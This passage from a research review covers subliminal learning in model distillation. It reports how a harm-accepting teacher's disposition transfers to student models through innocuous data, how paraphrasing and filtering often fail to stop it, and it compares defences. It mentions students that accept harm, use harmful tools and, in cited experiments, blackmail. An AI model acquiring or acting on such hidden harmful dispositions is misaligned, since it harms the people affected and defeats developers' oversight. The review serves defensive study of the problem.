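| Ministral-8B | None | 15.2 | 18.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Ministral-8B | 3.7 | 11.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Granite-4.1-8B | 14.2 | 12.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 23.5 | 28.1% |
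| Granite-4.1-8B | Ministral-8B | 14.7 | 27.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Granite-4.1-8B | 7.3 | 32.8% |

The gap remained significant for every combination of student and rewriter, including those with Qwen2.5-7B as the rewriter. Rewriting the harm-accepting teacher's answers also lowered harm avoidance in two of the three students. The largest drop came when Ministral rewrote them for Qwen2.5-7B. Ministral avoided harm in only 14.0% of scenarios before distillation, so it may have added its own tendency to accept harm to the teacher's. But that can't explain why Granite's rewriting raised harm avoidance to 53.8% in the original teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student and lowered it in the harm-accepting teacher's student.

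The paraphrases may have been too close to the originals. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, more than 90% of the words at divergence positions were still present. Between 63% and 66% were still divergence tokens, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words. Students mostly kept their accuracy gains, but Granite lost most of its 2-to-4-point gain when Ministral rewrote the answers.

Gisler and colleagues gave a rewriter a trait of its own by telling GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal. The model then paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, and a judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant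 for owls. The dolphin effect was almost as large (18.1 points) when the sentences insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. Blank and colleagues reproduced this kind of transfer with a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and again traced it to a single steering vector.

Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing weakens transfer, which seems to conflict with these results, but both can be right because the experiments differed. According to Gisler and colleagues, the earlier experiment used paraphrased prompts, so the student saw a different request from the one the teacher had answered. Gisler and colleagues kept the prompts the same, and the biased model wrote the paraphrases itself.

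Paraphrasing the prompts isn't reliable either. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried it on step-by-step maths reasoning, and many students still acquired the teacher's favourite animal. A developer can use any of these methods without knowing the trait, but has to check any model used for rewriting as carefully as a teacher.

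### Replacing some of the answers

Tang and Yen also replaced part of the harm-accepting teacher's data with the original teacher's answers to the same questions:

| Share of answers from the original teacher | Qwen2.5-7B harm avoidance | Granite-4.1-8B harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| 75% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

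Once half the training data came from the original teacher, Qwen2.5-7B did not differ significantly from a student trained only on that teacher's answers. Granite reached this point at three-quarters. The small peak at 75% is probably noise, since changing the seed alone moved harm avoidance by up to 9 points in other runs. No mixture significantly changed accuracy.

These shares are much larger than the 4% to 7% of answers that removed most of the blackmail or date confusion in the Gemini and Gemma experiments. In those experiments, researchers had found which prompts mattered for each trait, whereas science questions have no obvious connection to accepting harm. Replacement also needs a second teacher without the fault. Here the original teacher was just as accurate, so no capability was lost, but if the safer teacher were much weaker, the developer would have to give up some.

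### Limiting how much the student changes

Yanagisawa and colleagues developed a method that needs neither a second teacher nor any knowledge of the trait. Their liminal training adds a penalty when the student's predictions move away from those it made before distillation:

$$L(t) = L_{\text{seq}} + \lambda(t)\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the original student's probabilities and the current student's, calculated on the teacher's answers. The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero.

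The experiments used five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on data from a copy of itself that had a favourite animal. On maths reasoning, ordinary training raised the probability of naming that animal by an average of 3.32 points, while liminal training, which adds a penalty, raised it by 0.85. Maths scores rose by an average of 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training, although Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less with the penalty. Most of the average transfer came from Gemma-3-4B, where the penalty reduced it from 13.32 to 4.14 points. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well. Freezing some of the student's layers reduced transfer only partly, and freezing more layers lowered accuracy further.

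Feng and colleagues found that other ways of limiting a student can strengthen transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 number sequences generated by a copy of the model that loved cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all its weights, but 87% of the time when they used the most restricted form of LoRA, which allows only the least complex change to each weight matrix. Penalising the size of the weight changes also increased transfer. So did using more unique data, and with 500,000 examples, even students with all their weights updated strongly preferred cats.

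They suggest that a liking for cats is a simple change, and that a restricted student tends to fit the data in simple ways. Liminal training may work differently because it acts on the student's predictions, including the small shifts in its choice of words or numbers that reveal the teacher's trait. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also got more transfer in a related experiment with preference data when they held the student's predictions closer to the original model's. They chose the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer in each setting, so their figures show how much transfer is possible and may exceed what a typical developer would see.

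Both groups mostly studied simple preferences. Liminal training is promising, but until someone tests it on harm avoidance and across model families, it addresses a narrower problem than the one in *Imprinting*.

### Safety training after distillation

Tang and Yen compared three kinds of further training on students that had learned from either the original or the harm-accepting Qwen teacher. Safety fine-tuning used 5,000 responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Generic preference optimisation used the same prompts but gave the student two responses to each, with the safer one marked as preferred. Targeted preference optimisation used 5,000 pairs that GPT-5.6 wrote in the style of ManagerBench. In half of these pairs, the preferred response put people's safety ahead of the goal, and in the other half it accepted damage to cheap property.

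Both kinds of preference optimisation used a method called direct preference optimisation. If $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $p_0$ the probabilities of the distilled student before this training, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ was 0.1. The loss falls as the student comes to favour the preferred response more than it did before.

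In the table, the last three columns describe the harm-accepting teacher's student:

| Student | Further training | Harm avoidance, original teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher | Accuracy | Control pragmatism | HarmBench requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6% | 31.0% | 57.9% | 95.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety fine-tuning | 3.1% | 3.5% | 42.9% | 99.6% | 60.0% |
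| Qwen2.5-7B | Generic preference | 52.1% | 39.3% | 57.0% | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted preference | 54.0% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 95.1% | 22.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7% | 28.1% | 64.1% | 92.7% | 7.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Safety fine-tuning | 7.6% | 4.1% | 37.4% | 99.8% | 61.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Generic preference | 72.5% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 75.4% | 0.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Targeted preference | 62.6% | 55.0% | 63.8% | 84.8% | 6.0% |

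After safety fine-tuning, Tang and Yen's student models chose the harmful option almost every time, fulfilled most harmful requests and lost 13 to 27 points of accuracy. These results probably reflect the data or settings, because Zhang and colleagues reduced harmful answers in R1's students by fine-tuning them on safety examples with reasoning, with little loss of performance in maths or science. Tang and Yen also used a learning rate 20 times higher for fine-tuning than for preference optimisation, so their comparison doesn't show that one method is inherently better.

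Generic preference optimisation made every student safer without a significant loss of accuracy, but the original teacher's students remained safer than the harm-accepting teacher's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference hardly shrank, from 14.6 points to 12.8. The harm-accepting teacher's student still avoided harm less often than the original teacher's student had before this optimisation. For Granite, the difference fell from 16.6 points to 7.0, and harm avoidance rose far above either student's starting level. However, Granite also became much less likely to damage cheap property, as measured by control pragmatism.

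Targeted preference optimisation preserved more of Granite's control pragmatism but had no significant effect on refusals. It also requires the developer to know which disposition to correct, while the generic method needs only a general safety dataset. Because the targeted examples resemble ManagerBench, higher scores on that test are weak evidence of safer behaviour elsewhere.

The PropensityBench results are another reason for caution. After generic preference optimisation, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student used harmful tools in 26.3% of scenarios when the tools had harmful-sounding names, down from 74.6%. When the names sounded innocent, the rate only fell from 86.3% to 70.6%. The 26.3% figure also counts unfinished scenarios as safe, and the student left more than half of the scenarios with harmful-sounding names unfinished. Counting those as failures would raise the figure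 to about 81%.

### Removing a trait nobody has identified

Most of the targeted defences require the developer to know which trait to remove. For example, inoculation prompting adds the system prompt that gave the teacher its trait to the student's training examples, so the developer must know that prompt. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to identify an unknown trait from the student's weights. They say that all existing defences require knowledge of the trait, but this overlooks liminal training, which does not.

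Their method, STIFLE, has the teacher generate several datasets on different tasks and trains a separate copy of the student on each. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in weights from dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ the average change and $S$ the covariance matrix of the changes. The estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

The idea is that a trait changes the weights in much the same way whatever the task, while different tasks require different skills. Suppose three datasets move the student's weights by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 in the trait's direction, and by 2, 5 and 8 in a perpendicular direction that represents a skill. The skill dominates the average because its mean is 5 and the trait's is 1. But the trait's variance is only 0.005, compared with 6 for the skill. In this example, multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each mean by its variance, which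 gives 200 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks, including number sequences, maths reasoning and news summaries. They held out one task's student, estimated the direction from the other nine, and subtracted part of the held-out student's weight change along it. Some amount of subtraction removed the animal preference while preserving performance on the task. Subtracting far too much made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could use this to identify the hidden trait. The developer would then need a test for that trait to decide how much to subtract.

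The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no trait. It can also miss a trait that affects some datasets more than others. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because an unevenly transferred trait is less likely to appear reliably in the student. But in Askin and colleagues' experiments, much more misalignment passed through general prompts than through maths problems, so a dangerous trait can transfer unevenly and still reach the student. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences, in students with the same base model as the teacher, and left backdoors to future work.

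Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, reports a detector for traits carried in a model's vocabulary weights, which turn its internal activations into token scores. The detector ranked affected cases above clean ones more than 99% of the time in the setting tested, and changing these weights could repair the model. For conditional behaviour stored elsewhere in the network, Madl relies instead on governance and on records of where models and data came from.
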